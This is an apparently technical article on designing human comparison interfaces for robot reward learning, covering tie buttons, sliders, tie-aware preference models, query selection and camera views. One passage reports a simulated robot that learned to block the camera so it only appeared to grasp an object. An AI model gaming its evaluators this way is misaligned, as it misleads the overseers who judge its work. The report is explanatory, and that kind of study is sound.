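Only four people took part, all familiar with the field, so the study can't show how often ordinary users would skip, but it does show that skips can reveal a problem with the pairs. In the two tasks with a door and a window, the one person who did them skipped less often when the reward model had first trained on other tasks. With that earlier training, the robot tended to interact with the objects from early on, which probably made the clips easier to tell apart.

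*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for collecting several types of feedback. Its standard comparison format has values for left, right and equal, and equal again counts as half a vote for each side. There is no value for "I can't compare these", so a confused annotator has to give one of the three answers unless the builder adds a skip option.

Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent the confusion instead. They recruited roughly 100 paid annotators with no background in robotics or in training AI systems by trial and error. They gave them a description of the task, criteria for judging it, and five worked examples with a detailed analysis. They also mixed in pairs that experts had labelled, and discarded answers when accuracy on those pairs fell below a threshold. In a trial with clips of a car turning left, the examples and the filter each raised accuracy, and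 the final answers agreed with the experts' 98% of the time. Worked examples should help with state comparisons too, though they can't help an owner whose mug is out of sight.

The platform can also split one question into several. For clips of a simulated walking figure, annotators compared speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and "humanness" separately, with the same three answers for each. This suits states that are each better in a different respect. The owner can say that B is better for the plate and A is better for the laptop, without needing to press "equal". But these answers still don't show how much a racked plate is worth. In the walking experiment, the researchers typed in a target strength for each attribute, such as 1.0 for speed and 0.5 for stride, but the owner of the mug turned to comparisons because they couldn't supply numbers like these.

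### Should people have to choose?

The simplest design leaves out the "equal" button. A forced choice fits the Bradley-Terry formula without modification, and it records preferences too weak for people to state confidently. At a reward advantage of 0.4, for example, the formula predicts that people pick the better state about 60% of the time. Over 100 such answers, the learner can see which state people favor. With an "equal" button, many of these answers become ties, from which the learner can infer that the difference is small but not which state is better.

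A single weak preference gives the learner little information, though. If the learner knew the size of the advantage but not which state had it, an answer that is right 60% of the time would provide about 0.03 bits. A completely reliable answer would provide one bit, about 34 times as much.

The other worry about a third button is that people will use it to avoid thinking. Jon Krosnick and colleagues studied a similar option, "no opinion" in survey questionnaires, and published nine experiments from three household surveys in 2002. People chose "no opinion" more often if they had less education or put little effort into answering, and more often later in the questionnaire. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. The researchers concluded that offering it may keep people from reporting opinions they have.

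In consumer research, Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson reported in 2003 that when people could decline to choose a product, options that were average in every respect lost more than their share of choices. Some people had apparently been choosing these safe middle options to avoid a hard decision. Neither finding carries over directly, because declining to buy a camera is not the same as calling two cameras equal, and a pair of tables has no middle option. But both are reasons to expect that people will press an "equal" button more often when they are tired or the pair is hard to compare.

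Without a third button, the same people guess, and the learner treats their guesses as preferences. Random guesses cancel out over many answers, but the first 25 are too few for that. If someone always presses the left button when unsure, the builder can turn this habit into random noise by randomly swapping which state appears on the left. Swapping doesn't help when an owner can't see the mug and so decides by the plate every time.

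In a study by Hejna and Sadigh, four users each trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point. Learning held up as long as at least about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. Someone who guesses on half the pairs and answers the rest correctly would be right about 75% of the time. Four users and one simple task don't establish a general limit, but the results suggest that occasional guesses do no harm, while constant guessing does.

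A builder who wants to keep forced choice could show the same pair several times. If the answers split evenly, the two states are probably about equal. Kazemi (2018) objects in *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles* that repetition often requires too many queries and relies on the unrealistic assumption that errors are independent. For example, a mug that is hidden from view stays hidden each time the pair is shown, so the person may keep making the same mistake. Kazemi instead models a person who answers only when quite sure.

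People still want to express ties when the interface has no "equal" button. If it has an "I don't know" button, some people will use that for ties, as seems to have happened with the rankings without ties in the study by Ou and colleagues.

Forced choice makes sense when a large crowd judges clear pictures and the builder can collect many answers per pair. An owner who teaches a robot at home with 100 answers should get a third button, and preferably a fourth. To discourage people from using these buttons to avoid choosing, the builder can ask them in the instructions to pick a side even when their preference is slight.

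### A slider for how much better

The buttons above record which state is better but not by how much. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced left, right and equal with a score between 0 and 1 for each pair of clips. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and a person might enter 0.87 to show a weak preference for one clip.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses a slider that runs from −1 to 1, with no preference at 0. The slider's distance from the middle is proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches the end. If this owner moves it to the end for any difference of 7 or more between two tables, a difference of 3.5 puts it halfway between the middle and the end. This threshold varies widely between people, so the learner estimates it together with the reward function.

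Pressing the button for A tells the learner only that A has the higher reward. Moving the slider halfway towards A also tells it how much higher, relative to the owner's scale, which rules out far more reward functions. In a driving simulation with simulated users, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a choice of A, B or "About Equal". They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. After 20 answers, the slider scored about 0.1 higher with each of the three methods used to pick pairs.

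In that simulation, a user without random errors answered "About Equal" whenever the difference was less than half of what they would call strong. Real people might choose that answer less often, so the comparison could be unfair to the three-answer format. Wilde and colleagues think the comparison is fair, because in a simpler driving task the three answers did better under this assumption than in earlier work that modelled them differently.

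They then ran two studies in which real people compared clips of a robot serving a drink. Participants gave 10 answers with each method, and the slider had 21 positions. The pairs for this comparison were random in the first study and chosen to be informative in the second.

| Measure | First study (18 people): slider | First study: three buttons | Second study (14 people): slider | Second study: three buttons |
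|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of further answers (closer to 0 is better) | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| Rating of the movement the robot learned (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Expressiveness (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The slider was clearly better for prediction, and the buttons were clearly easier to use. The differences in the other two rows aren't statistically significant.

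The prediction score is the logarithm of the probability that the learner assigned to a person's answers to 10 further slider queries. If these are natural logarithms, the gap of 15 in the first study means that the learner trained with the slider gave each answer about 4.5 times the probability, on average. But a learner that treated all 21 positions as equally likely would score about −30, and even the best result here is hardly better than that for predicting exact positions. Wilde and colleagues suspect that their model of how people place the slider is inaccurate.

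A test made of slider queries might also favour the method that trained on slider answers, so the researchers repeated the first study's analysis with a test set in which half the answers came from the buttons. The slider method still predicted better.

The robot learned more about people's preferences from the slider, but people didn't like its movement any better. Wilde and colleagues suggest that 10 answers were enough to find a good movement with either method, and that a harder task might show a difference. The buttons are the better choice for an owner who only wants a tidy table, since they are easier to use and the result was about as good. A slider is more useful when the learner also has to predict how much worse one bad table is than another.

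The middle of the slider has the same problem as the "equal" button. An owner who can't find the mug will probably leave the slider at 0, and the learner will record a tie. The slider therefore needs an "I can't tell" button next to it. The slider also shouldn't accept an answer until the person has touched it, because an untouched slider looks the same as a deliberate tie.

### Recommended buttons

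The wordings below follow from the arguments above. None of these studies tested them against each other on table scenes, so a builder should try them on a few people first.

| Purpose | Answers to offer | What the learner does with the last ones | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what the owner prefers | "Left is better", "Right is better", "Equally good or equally bad", "I can't tell" | Records a tie for "equally good or equally bad"; discards "I can't tell" | Keeps a judgement about the tables apart from a problem with the pictures |
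| Asking about one feature | "Left is further from the laptop", "Right is further from the laptop", "I see no difference", "I can't see the mug" | Treats "I see no difference" as a small difference in that feature; discards "I can't see the mug" | A person can see both mugs and still miss a centimetre |
| Steering exploration towards a known goal | "Left is closer to the goal", "Right is closer to the goal", "I don't know" | Discards "I don't know" | Mistakes only slow the robot down, so a separate tie button adds little |
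| Many answers per pair from a large crowd | "Left is better", "Right is better", "Skip" | Discards skips, but counts them | Split answers reveal the ties, and nobody has to guess at a picture they can't read |
| Learning how strong a preference is | A slider with "Equally good or equally bad" in the middle, plus "I can't tell" | Records the slider's position; discards "I can't tell" | Gives better predictions, for people willing to accept a harder interface |

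"Equally good or equally bad" is longer than "States are equal", but it makes clear that the question is about how good the tables are, not whether they look alike. The words "or equally bad" are for the owner who sees coffee in the laptop in both pictures and would hesitate to call either one good.

When the owner presses "I can't tell", the interface can ask why and offer two answers, "I can't see enough" and "Each is better in a different way". The first means the builder should fix the view, and the second means the learner should try an easier trade-off. The extra click also discourages people from pressing the button just to get through the pairs quickly.

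The instructions should show an example for each button, such as the plate in the left or right slot for "equally good or equally bad" and the mug behind the screen for "I can't tell". They should also include a sentence such as "If you lean even slightly towards one table, choose it." This keeps many of the weak preferences that a forced choice would have recorded.

The system should save which button the person pressed, along with the pair of states and the exact views shown. If it saves only half a vote for each state, nobody can later tell whether the owner was indifferent or the mug was out of sight.

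## From answers to a reward estimate and the next question

When the owner picks A or B, the learner updates its estimate with the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula has only two outcomes, so an "equal" answer doesn't fit. The learner can discard the answer, count it as half a vote for each table, or use a longer formula with "equal" as a third outcome. This choice affects how much the learner learns from each answer, its estimate of how strong the owner's preferences are, and which pair it should show next.

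"Equal" here means the owner judged the two tables about equally good. The learner should discard "I can't tell" answers whichever method it uses.

### One "equal" answer, treated three ways

Suppose the learner has three equally likely hypotheses about snapshots A and B: A's reward is 4 higher, B's reward is 4 higher, or their rewards are equal. The owner then presses "equal".

- **Discard it.** All three hypotheses stay at 33%.
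- **Train towards 50/50.** Half a vote for each table raises the third hypothesis to 65%.
- **Model it as a third outcome.** With the formula and settings below, the third hypothesis rises to 85%.

Christiano and colleagues used the second treatment for video clips. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook on image-generating systems, describes a more general version, in which the label for a pair can be any number between 0 and 1. These labels usually come from averaging several raters' judgments, and training adjusts the rewards until the predicted win rates match the observed ones.

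A label of 0.5 can therefore mean that one owner finds the tables equally good, or that five people strongly prefer A while five others strongly prefer B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree. In a household where one person worries about the laptop and another about the plates, averaging their answers would teach the robot that nobody minds either way. Keeping a separate record for each person avoids this.

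### Deriving the threshold model

The reward advantage of A is d = R(A) − R(B). One way to read the Bradley-Terry formula is that the owner perceives d plus a random error, and picks A if the sum is above zero. If the error follows the logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal bell curve, the chance of picking A is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), as in Bradley-Terry.

In 1967, P. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added the perception threshold δ to this. The owner picks A only if the perceived difference is above δ, picks B only if it is below −δ, and otherwise answers "equal". This gives

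P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + d))

P(equal) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

We can check the last step by writing a for exp(δ − d) and b for exp(δ + d). Then 1 − 1/(1 + a) − 1/(1 + b) equals (ab − 1) / ((1 + a)(1 + b)), and ab is exp(2δ) because the two d's cancel.

With δ at 0, "equal" has zero probability and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. With δ at 1 and two equally good tables, the owner answers A 27% of the time, B 27% and "equal" 46%. If A has an advantage of 2, these figures become 73%, 5% and 22%. The threshold δ is the advantage at which the owner picks the better table half the time.

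An "equal" answer is strong evidence against a large difference but weak evidence against a small one. At an advantage of 4, the chance of an "equal" answer is only 4%, which is why the third hypothesis above rose to 85%. If the competing hypotheses had been advantages of 1 instead of 4, the third hypothesis would have risen only from 33% to 38%.

### Davidson's alternative

Roger Davidson proposed a different formula in 1970. He wanted to keep a property of Bradley-Terry that the threshold model loses, namely that the chance of A divided by the chance of B is always exp(d). This follows from an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, and it means that adding a third button shouldn't change the odds between the first two. Davidson also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of A and B (the square root of their product). Together, these give

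P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν · exp(−d/2))

P(equal) = 2ν · exp(−d/2) · P(A)

where ν controls how common ties are. The table compares the two models after setting ν to 0.86, so that both predict 46% ties for equally good tables. The percentages are rounded, so some rows don't add up to 100.

| Advantage of A | Bradley-Terry: A / B | Threshold model, δ = 1: A / equal / B | Davidson, ν = 0.86: A / equal / B |
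|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 27 / 46 / 27 | 27 / 46 / 27 |
| 1 | 73 / 27 | 50 / 38 / 12 | 41 / 43 / 15 |
| 2 | 88 / 12 | 73 / 22 / 5 | 57 / 36 / 8 |
| 4 | 98 / 2 | 95 / 4 / 1 | 80 / 19 / 1 |

In Davidson's model, ties become rare much more slowly as the difference grows, so the estimate suffers less when an owner overlooks a full mug and calls two very different tables equal. But the learner also learns less from an honest "equal". In the example with three hypotheses, that answer would raise the probability of the third to 55% instead of 85%.

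The effect of discarding ties also depends on the model. If people behave as Davidson assumed, the remaining answers still have the right odds, so discarding ties loses data but doesn't bias the estimate. If people have a threshold, the remaining answers come disproportionately from moments when the difference seemed large. At a true advantage of 2 and δ = 1, 94% of them favour A, and a Bradley-Terry learner would estimate the advantage at 2.74.

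### What 50/50 training assumes

Learners usually fit rewards by minimising a *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer. For an "equal" answer, the losses of the two treatments are:

50/50: ½ · log(1 + exp(−d)) + ½ · log(1 + exp(d))

Threshold model: log(1 + exp(δ − d)) + log(1 + exp(δ + d)) − log(exp(2δ) − 1)

The last term of the threshold loss doesn't contain d, so it doesn't affect the rewards as long as δ is fixed. As δ approaches 0, the other two terms approach log(1 + exp(−d)) + log(1 + exp(d)), which is exactly twice the 50/50 loss. So 50/50 training treats a tie as if it came from someone who can detect almost any difference, however small, and gives it half the weight that the threshold loss would.

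The slope of the loss measures how strongly an answer changes the estimate. If the learner currently puts A ahead by 2, an "equal" answer has a slope of 0.38 under 50/50 training and 0.68 under the threshold model with δ = 1. The 50/50 slope never exceeds 0.5, whereas the slope for a clear vote for B approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

50/50 training also uses plain Bradley-Terry for the clear answers, which makes preferences look weaker than they are. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out by how much. They assumed that people follow the threshold model but have no tie button, and so flip a coin whenever they would have pressed it. On average, coin flips have the same effect as half votes. With θ = exp(δ), the estimated advantage comes to

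d + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²) · exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ · exp(−d)) ]

When the true advantage is 2 and δ = 1, the formula gives 1.67. The estimate is never more than log((1 + θ²) / (2θ)) below the true advantage, or 0.43 at δ = 1, but the difference can still be a large share of a small preference. Since the formula always gives a larger estimate for a larger true advantage, it never reverses the order of two tables.

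### When δ is wrong

The threshold model removes this bias only if δ is about right. The table shows the estimate a learner would reach after very many answers to a single pair, when the owner's true δ is 1. A learner that fits one reward function to many pairs would average out some of the distortion.

| Treatment of "equal" | Estimate when the true advantage is 0.5 | Estimate when it is 2 |
|---|---|---|
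| Discard | 0.73 | 2.74 |
| 50/50 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| Threshold model, δ set to 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Threshold model, δ set to 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Threshold model, δ set to 2 | 1.03 | 2.94 |

If δ is set too low, the learner underestimates all differences in value, because it takes every "equal" to mean that the two tables are nearly identical in value. When δ is too high, it takes every clear choice to mean a large difference, which inflates small differences the most proportionally. With δ at 2, for example, the learner doubles an advantage of 0.5 but increases an advantage of 2 by only about half, so it estimates the second preference as less than three times as strong as the first when it is really four times as strong.

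The distortion matters because it differs between pairs, and owners use comparisons to teach trade-offs. A robot that overrates small differences may leave a plate out of the rack to move the mug a few centimetres further from the laptop. If the distortion were the same for every pair, it wouldn't matter, because the unit of reward is arbitrary.

One way to choose δ is to start from how often people should call equally good states equal. If that share is p, then δ = log((1 + p) / (1 − p)). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) assumed a share of one half in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, which makes δ about 1.1. That is a reasonable starting value when nothing is known about the person.

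To measure p, it is better to show people two pictures that look different but have the same value to the owner, such as a plate in the left or the right slot of the rack. Two identical pictures don't work, because people would press "equal" almost every time and the formula would give an enormous δ. The random error in the model represents people's uncertainty about how good the tables are, and they have no such uncertainty when the pictures are the same.

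People also differ in how often they answer "equal". Someone with a δ of 0.5 calls equally good tables equal 24% of the time, and someone with a δ of 2 does so 76% of the time. If a system pools their answers and uses one δ for both, the second person will seem to care less about everything. Language models differ too. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Qwen2 which pairs in a set of over 160,000 were equally good, Llama 3 found 847 ties and Qwen2 found 3,553.

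The remedy is to estimate δ together with the rewards, separately for each person. *Asking Easy Questions* tested this with 100 simulated users, each with a random δ between 0 and 2. The learner was given no information about δ except that it couldn't be negative. It learned more slowly than a learner given each user's δ, but faster than one that offered no "About Equal" answer.

### Ties in training language models

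Developers also train language models on comparisons, using pairs of written responses instead of pairs of tables. Many use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which skips the separate reward function and adjusts the language model directly to make preferred responses more likely than they were in a reference copy of the model. Standard DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model and does not model ties.

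Large developers have therefore often discarded them. Chen and colleagues report that the Llama 3 team dropped pairs with similar responses, and that the Qwen2 team kept only the most and least preferred responses from each batch.

To find out what this costs, Chen and colleagues had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and the worst translation formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They trained several versions:

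- Plain DPO did worse with the tied pairs than without them. The tied pairs still had a "winner", the translation with the very slightly higher score, so this is a result about forced choice and not about half votes.
- The versions that used the threshold model or Davidson's model didn't lose quality when the tied pairs were added. They did about as well as plain DPO without ties, while staying closer to the reference copy.

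The tied pairs brought no large gain in translation quality, but they helped the models recognise ties. A model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new ties. With tied pairs and the threshold model, the figures were 75% and 72%. The model trained only on clear pairs also predicted a strong preference for many tied pairs. If ties are discarded, the learner gets no examples of differences that don't matter, so there is a real risk that it will predict preferences that people don't have. Davidson's model did about as well overall as the threshold model, so the choice between them probably matters less than using one of them.

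Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, also used the threshold model. They trained two language models on sets of 20,000 pairs with 0 to 30% ties, where a tie meant that GPT-4 gave both responses the same quality score. Their method predicted preferences better than plain DPO, even on data without ties. They suggest that the threshold also absorbs some of the label noise. Their analysis shows that if the language model already gives two tied responses the same reward, the threshold model makes no change, whereas plain DPO still pushes one of them down.

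Liu and colleagues trained on the ties that Llama 3 and Qwen2 had found. Models trained on data with a larger share of ties won more comparisons against a plain DPO model. The researchers also corrected data without ties by subtracting the bias in the formula above. In a small language model, this raised the accuracy of predicted preferences from 53% to 60% at θ = 5, the best of the three values they tried.

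None of these three studies used "equal" answers from people. Liu and colleagues call this their main limitation and attribute it to the cost of collecting such answers. A robot owner's "equal" could be better than a language model's because the owner is the authority on what they want, but it could also be worse because the owner may not be able to see the mug.

Plain Bradley-Terry has remained the norm since then. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the standard way to build a reward model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still calls it the most common way in August 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of ties first among Bradley-Terry's limitations. It suggests remedies including a *margin*, a minimum gap between the rewards of the chosen and the rejected response. A reward model trained with a fixed margin uses the threshold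 model's formula for clear answers but still can't learn from a tie.

The threshold idea has also been applied to generated video. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trained its reward model with a version of Bradley-Terry that includes ties, because the plain version often gave tied videos clearly different rewards. It set the tie parameter to 5, which in Rao and Kupper's formula would mean a δ of about 1.6 and ties on two thirds of equally good pairs.

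Throwing away the ties is workable when training a language model on 160,000 pairs, but it loses too much data when an owner gives only 100 answers, perhaps 30 of them "equal".

### Choosing pairs that people can answer

After updating its estimate, the learner picks the next pair. A poorly chosen pair can waste many answers. At a reward difference of 0.1, a person forced to choose picks the better state only 52.5% of the time, so establishing which state is better with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,000 answers.

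Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, proved a general version of this. If a learner can't choose its pairs, and the two states in each pair happen to be nearly equal, the number of noisy answers it needs can grow exponentially with the required accuracy. If it can choose the pairs, it can estimate the weights in the reward function efficiently even from noisy answers. Their proof assumes the learner can construct any pair, which isn't possible when the pairs must come from a pool of realistic tables.

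*Volume removal* is an older way to choose the next question. The learner gives every hypothesis about the reward function a weight. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under that hypothesis. It chooses the pair of states whose answer should remove the most total weight.

In a forced choice, two identical states score as well under this method as any pair can. Each answer has a 50% chance under every hypothesis, so whichever state the owner picks, every weight falls by half. This removes half of the total weight but leaves the hypotheses exactly as likely relative to each other as before. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that identical options are always an optimal choice for this method. The method worked in earlier studies only because the search for the best pair tended to get stuck on other pairs before finding an identical one.

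The pairs that volume removal finds may still be very hard to compare. In the paper's example, a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal splits the range in the middle, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart.

*Information gain* avoids this. It measures how much an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward function, in bits, and it equals

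(the learner's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's own uncertainty when answering)

The first part favours pairs where the learner can't predict the answer, and the second penalises pairs the person can't decide between. For two identical states in a forced choice, both parts are 1 bit, so the gain is 0.

The next table applies both methods to the two hypotheses from the mug and laptop example, that spills matter most or that racked plates matter most. Both hypotheses are equally likely. In the "clear trade-off", A is better by 3 under the first hypothesis and B is better by 3 under the second.

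| Pair | Answers offered | Weight removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical tables | A, B | 50% | 0 bits |
| Clear trade-off | A, B | 50% | 0.72 bits |
| Identical tables | A, B, equal (δ = 1) | 64% | 0 bits |
| Clear trade-off | A, B, equal (δ = 1) | 59% | 0.77 bits |

With two buttons, volume removal gives the useless question the same score as the useful one. Adding the third button means identical options are no longer always optimal, and it improved volume removal in the paper's simulations. But in this example, volume removal still gives the identical tables the higher score.

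Like the threshold model, information gain measures a question's difficulty only by the difference in reward, so it doesn't account for a mug that isn't visible in the picture. The paper acknowledges that the method can be no better than its model of the person.

### Why three answers carry less than 1.58 bits

A third possible answer raises the maximum information a query can yield from 1 bit to log₂(3), about 1.58 bits. A query reaches this maximum only if the learner considers all three answers equally likely and the owner has no doubt which one is right.

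The second condition can't hold in the threshold model. Even when two tables are worth the same, an owner with a δ of 1 says so only 46% of the time. In the example with three hypotheses (A ahead by 4, B ahead by 4, or no difference), an answer gives 0.79 bits on average, half the maximum. A forced choice on the same pair gives 0.58 bits, so adding the "equal" button increases the information per answer by about a third.

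The first condition usually fails too. After about 20 answers the learner can predict many of the next ones, and the pool may not contain a pair for which A, B and "equal" are all equally likely. These figures also assume that the owner behaves as the model predicts.

### How *Asking Easy Questions* tested this

The study dates from 2019, and people judged trajectories in it, not single states. The simulations covered four tasks:

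- an abstract system with six numbers for its state;
- a car driving near another car;
- a robot that tosses an object into a basket;
- a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a mobile base, reaching around obstacles.

For each task, the researchers created 100 simulated users with random preferences. The learner chose from 500,000 possible pairs. At each step, it drew 100 sets of weights that fitted the answers so far and used them to estimate each pair's information gain. Choosing pairs by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in every task, with and without the "About Equal" answer. The result also held in three tasks where the learner could generate its own trajectories instead of choosing from a fixed pool.

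The researchers also counted how often the simulated users answered wrongly, by picking the trajectory with the lower reward, and averaged the counts across users.

| Task | Method | Wrong, forced choice | Wrong, with "About Equal" | "About Equal" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract system | Information gain | 2.8 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| | Volume removal | 6.0 | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| Driving | Information gain | 3.5 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
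| | Volume removal | 5.3 | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| Tossing | Information gain | 3.3 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| | Volume removal | 5.6 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| Reaching | Information gain | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.1 |
| | Volume removal | 5.1 | 2.1 | 11.3 |

The "About Equal" option cut errors by at least half in every row, but it also replaced many correct answers. In the driving task with information gain, users made 1.8 fewer errors but said "About Equal" 9 times. Similarly, the threshold formula predicts that at an advantage of 2 and δ = 1, about two in three "equal" answers replace a choice that would have been correct.

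Fewer errors alone might therefore not explain why the learner did better with the third answer. To test whether the "About Equal" answers themselves helped, the researchers reran the simulations but discarded those answers. They also removed the pairs judged about equal from the pool so that the learner wouldn't ask about them again. The learner did worse in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks, with either method of choosing pairs. Discarding the answers made very little difference in the abstract system.

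This is the most direct evidence that a learner should use ties, but it comes from simulated users who followed the threshold model with a δ of 1, and the learner assumed the same model and δ. Real owners won't match the model as closely.

The user studies didn't test the third answer, because participants had to choose between two trajectories. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 in the study with a real Fetch robot. Each participant first ranked the features by importance, to help them stay consistent. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced which.

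After every question, participants rated how easy it had been to choose. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that participants said they couldn't tell apart. At the end of those two tasks, they compared the movements the robot had learned with each method and preferred those from information gain.

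### Waiting, batches and when to stop

Choosing pairs well takes computing time, and the owner has to wait for it. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, report that participants in an earlier study complained about the wait. They suggest choosing several pairs at once. The owner can then answer without waiting between questions, and several people with the same preferences can answer at the same time.

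Biyik and colleagues look for batches of pairs that are both informative and different from each other, because the ten pairs with the highest information gain may be nearly identical. If the most informative question puts the mug 20 centimetres from the laptop, the next best may put it at 21. Larger batches mean less waiting but use the owner's answers less well, since the learner can't adapt until the batch is finished. For snapshots, the system can also render the pool in advance and score the next pairs while the owner looks at the current one.

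The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. *Asking Easy Questions* assigns each question a cost, measured in the same unit as information gain, and subtracts it from the gain. The learner stops when the result is negative for every remaining question. Continuing would not help, because under the model's assumptions a question never becomes more informative after the learner has heard other answers.

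If the builder sets the cost of a question at 0.1 bits, the robot stops asking when no pair in the pool is expected to provide more information than that. In the simulations, this rule came close to the best possible total of information minus cost. The researchers had tuned the cost on one set of 100 simulated users and tested it on another. A builder could also set a higher cost for pairs that take longer to inspect. The study set a lower cost for pairs in which one feature differed much more than the others, because such pairs may be easier to interpret.

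## Letting people look around the scene

If the mug is hidden in the picture, no formula for the answers can make up for that. The interface can offer more views or let the owner move the camera. Both take time, and the owner may then base their answers on things the robot can't detect.

### How a fixed camera produces wrong answers

Objects block the camera's view of other objects. When the camera is in front of the table, for example, the open laptop hides anything behind its screen, so tables that differ only there look equal. Unlike errors from careless clicks, which are spread over the whole table, these errors all involve the same area, and a robot trained on the resulting estimate has an incentive to put mugs there.

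A picture also flattens the scene. The table below shows how the picture changes when a mug moves 10 centimetres. The figures are for an 8-centimetre mug, 1.5 metres from the camera, in the middle of a picture 800 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view.

| Camera | Mug moves sideways | Mug moves away, across the table | Mug moves up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the table | Shifts 46 pixels | Gets 2 pixels narrower | Shifts 46 pixels |
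| Looking down at 45 degrees | Shifts 46 pixels | Shifts 31 pixels | Shifts 34 pixels |
| Directly overhead | Shifts 46 pixels | Shifts 46 pixels | Gets 3 pixels wider |

Hardly anyone looking from table height would notice that the mug had moved 10 centimetres towards a laptop behind it. From overhead, a mug the robot is holding above the keyboard looks much like one standing on it.

The 45-degree camera is a compromise, and it makes height hard to tell from distance, because the mug moves up the picture whether it is lifted or moved further away. A mug 10 centimetres above the table appears in the same place as one standing 10 centimetres further back. The raised mug looks about 10% larger, and it may cast a different shadow if the simulator draws shadows, but a hurried owner has few other cues for telling the two apart.

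Some differences are too small to see from any angle. A sideways difference of one centimetre spans about 5 pixels here, and half that if the camera is twice as far away.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

These errors get worse when a robot trains on them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which presents work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that had to grasp objects while people compared video clips of its attempts. The robot ended up putting its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

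The robot could learn this without any information about the camera. Training reinforces whatever behavior people prefer, and holding a hand between the camera and an object is probably easier than grasping the object. Video didn't help the evaluators either, since a fixed camera has the same blind spot in every frame.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. It gives no figures for how well the lines worked. Another camera angle would have shown the gap between the hand and the object directly.

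The same thing can happen with snapshots. In a pool of randomly arranged tables, few will happen to look better than they are, so at first a blind spot mostly leaves the learner with less information. But if the robot trains on the learned reward function and the states it produces go into the pool, tables that only look good will become more common. After each round of training, the builder should check the highest-scoring states from several angles, even if the annotators see only one.

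### One fixed view

A single picture of each state is the quickest option, and the owner has no controls to learn. But with only one view, what the owner can see depends on the camera's position.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, built a planner that chooses camera positions for showing how someone operates an appliance, such as an air fryer. It scores a view on five points:

- The part that matters is visible and takes up about 20% of the picture.
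- Several sides of that part are visible.
- The camera faces the front of the part and is the right way up.
- Enough of the surroundings remain in the picture to make sense of it.
- The camera stays close to its previous position.

The planner multiplies the five scores, so a view that hides the part completely can't make up for that with its other scores. The first four scores apply directly to snapshots. The fifth is useful too, because an owner who sees every pair from a new angle has to find the laptop again each time.

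To test the planner, Jia and colleagues showed 21 people videos of five appliance tasks, each filmed in three ways. Averaged over six criteria, including how visible the action was and how well the camera avoided obstructions, the planned views scored 4.53 out of 5, compared with 2.24 for a fixed camera and 2.02 for a camera placed to show as many surfaces of the whole appliance as possible, in balanced proportions. People ranked the planned views first in 101 of 105 cases.

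That difference is large, but it only measures how people rated the views. They didn't have to answer questions about what the appliance was doing, and they couldn't move the camera. The fixed camera was also in the default position that came with the appliance models, so a more carefully placed one might have been rated higher.

A second experiment in the same study suggests that the views people like don't always show what they need. Three AI models had to read the setting of a part, such as a timer knob, from a single picture. On average, they were right 69% of the time with the planned views, 51% with the fixed camera, and 55% with a camera position chosen by a system trained on people's preferences among viewpoints. People may differ from these models, but a builder shouldn't choose a default view just because testers find it attractive.

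In a state comparison, the system usually knows which objects differ between A and B. It can render a dozen views of both states, reject any that hide one of those objects in either state, and keep the one in which the differences look largest. The plate and the laptop must also stay in the picture, because a close-up of the mug would show its position clearly but leave out half of the trade-off.

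Camera positions are best planned before the owner arrives, because the planner by Jia and colleagues needs 5 to 10 seconds per action for an appliance, even on a powerful graphics card. It tries 15 starting positions and refines the best three, because small camera movements don't help when something large hides the target completely. It can still miss a narrow gap through which the target would be visible, and no camera outside a closed cupboard can show a mug inside it.

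### Several fixed views

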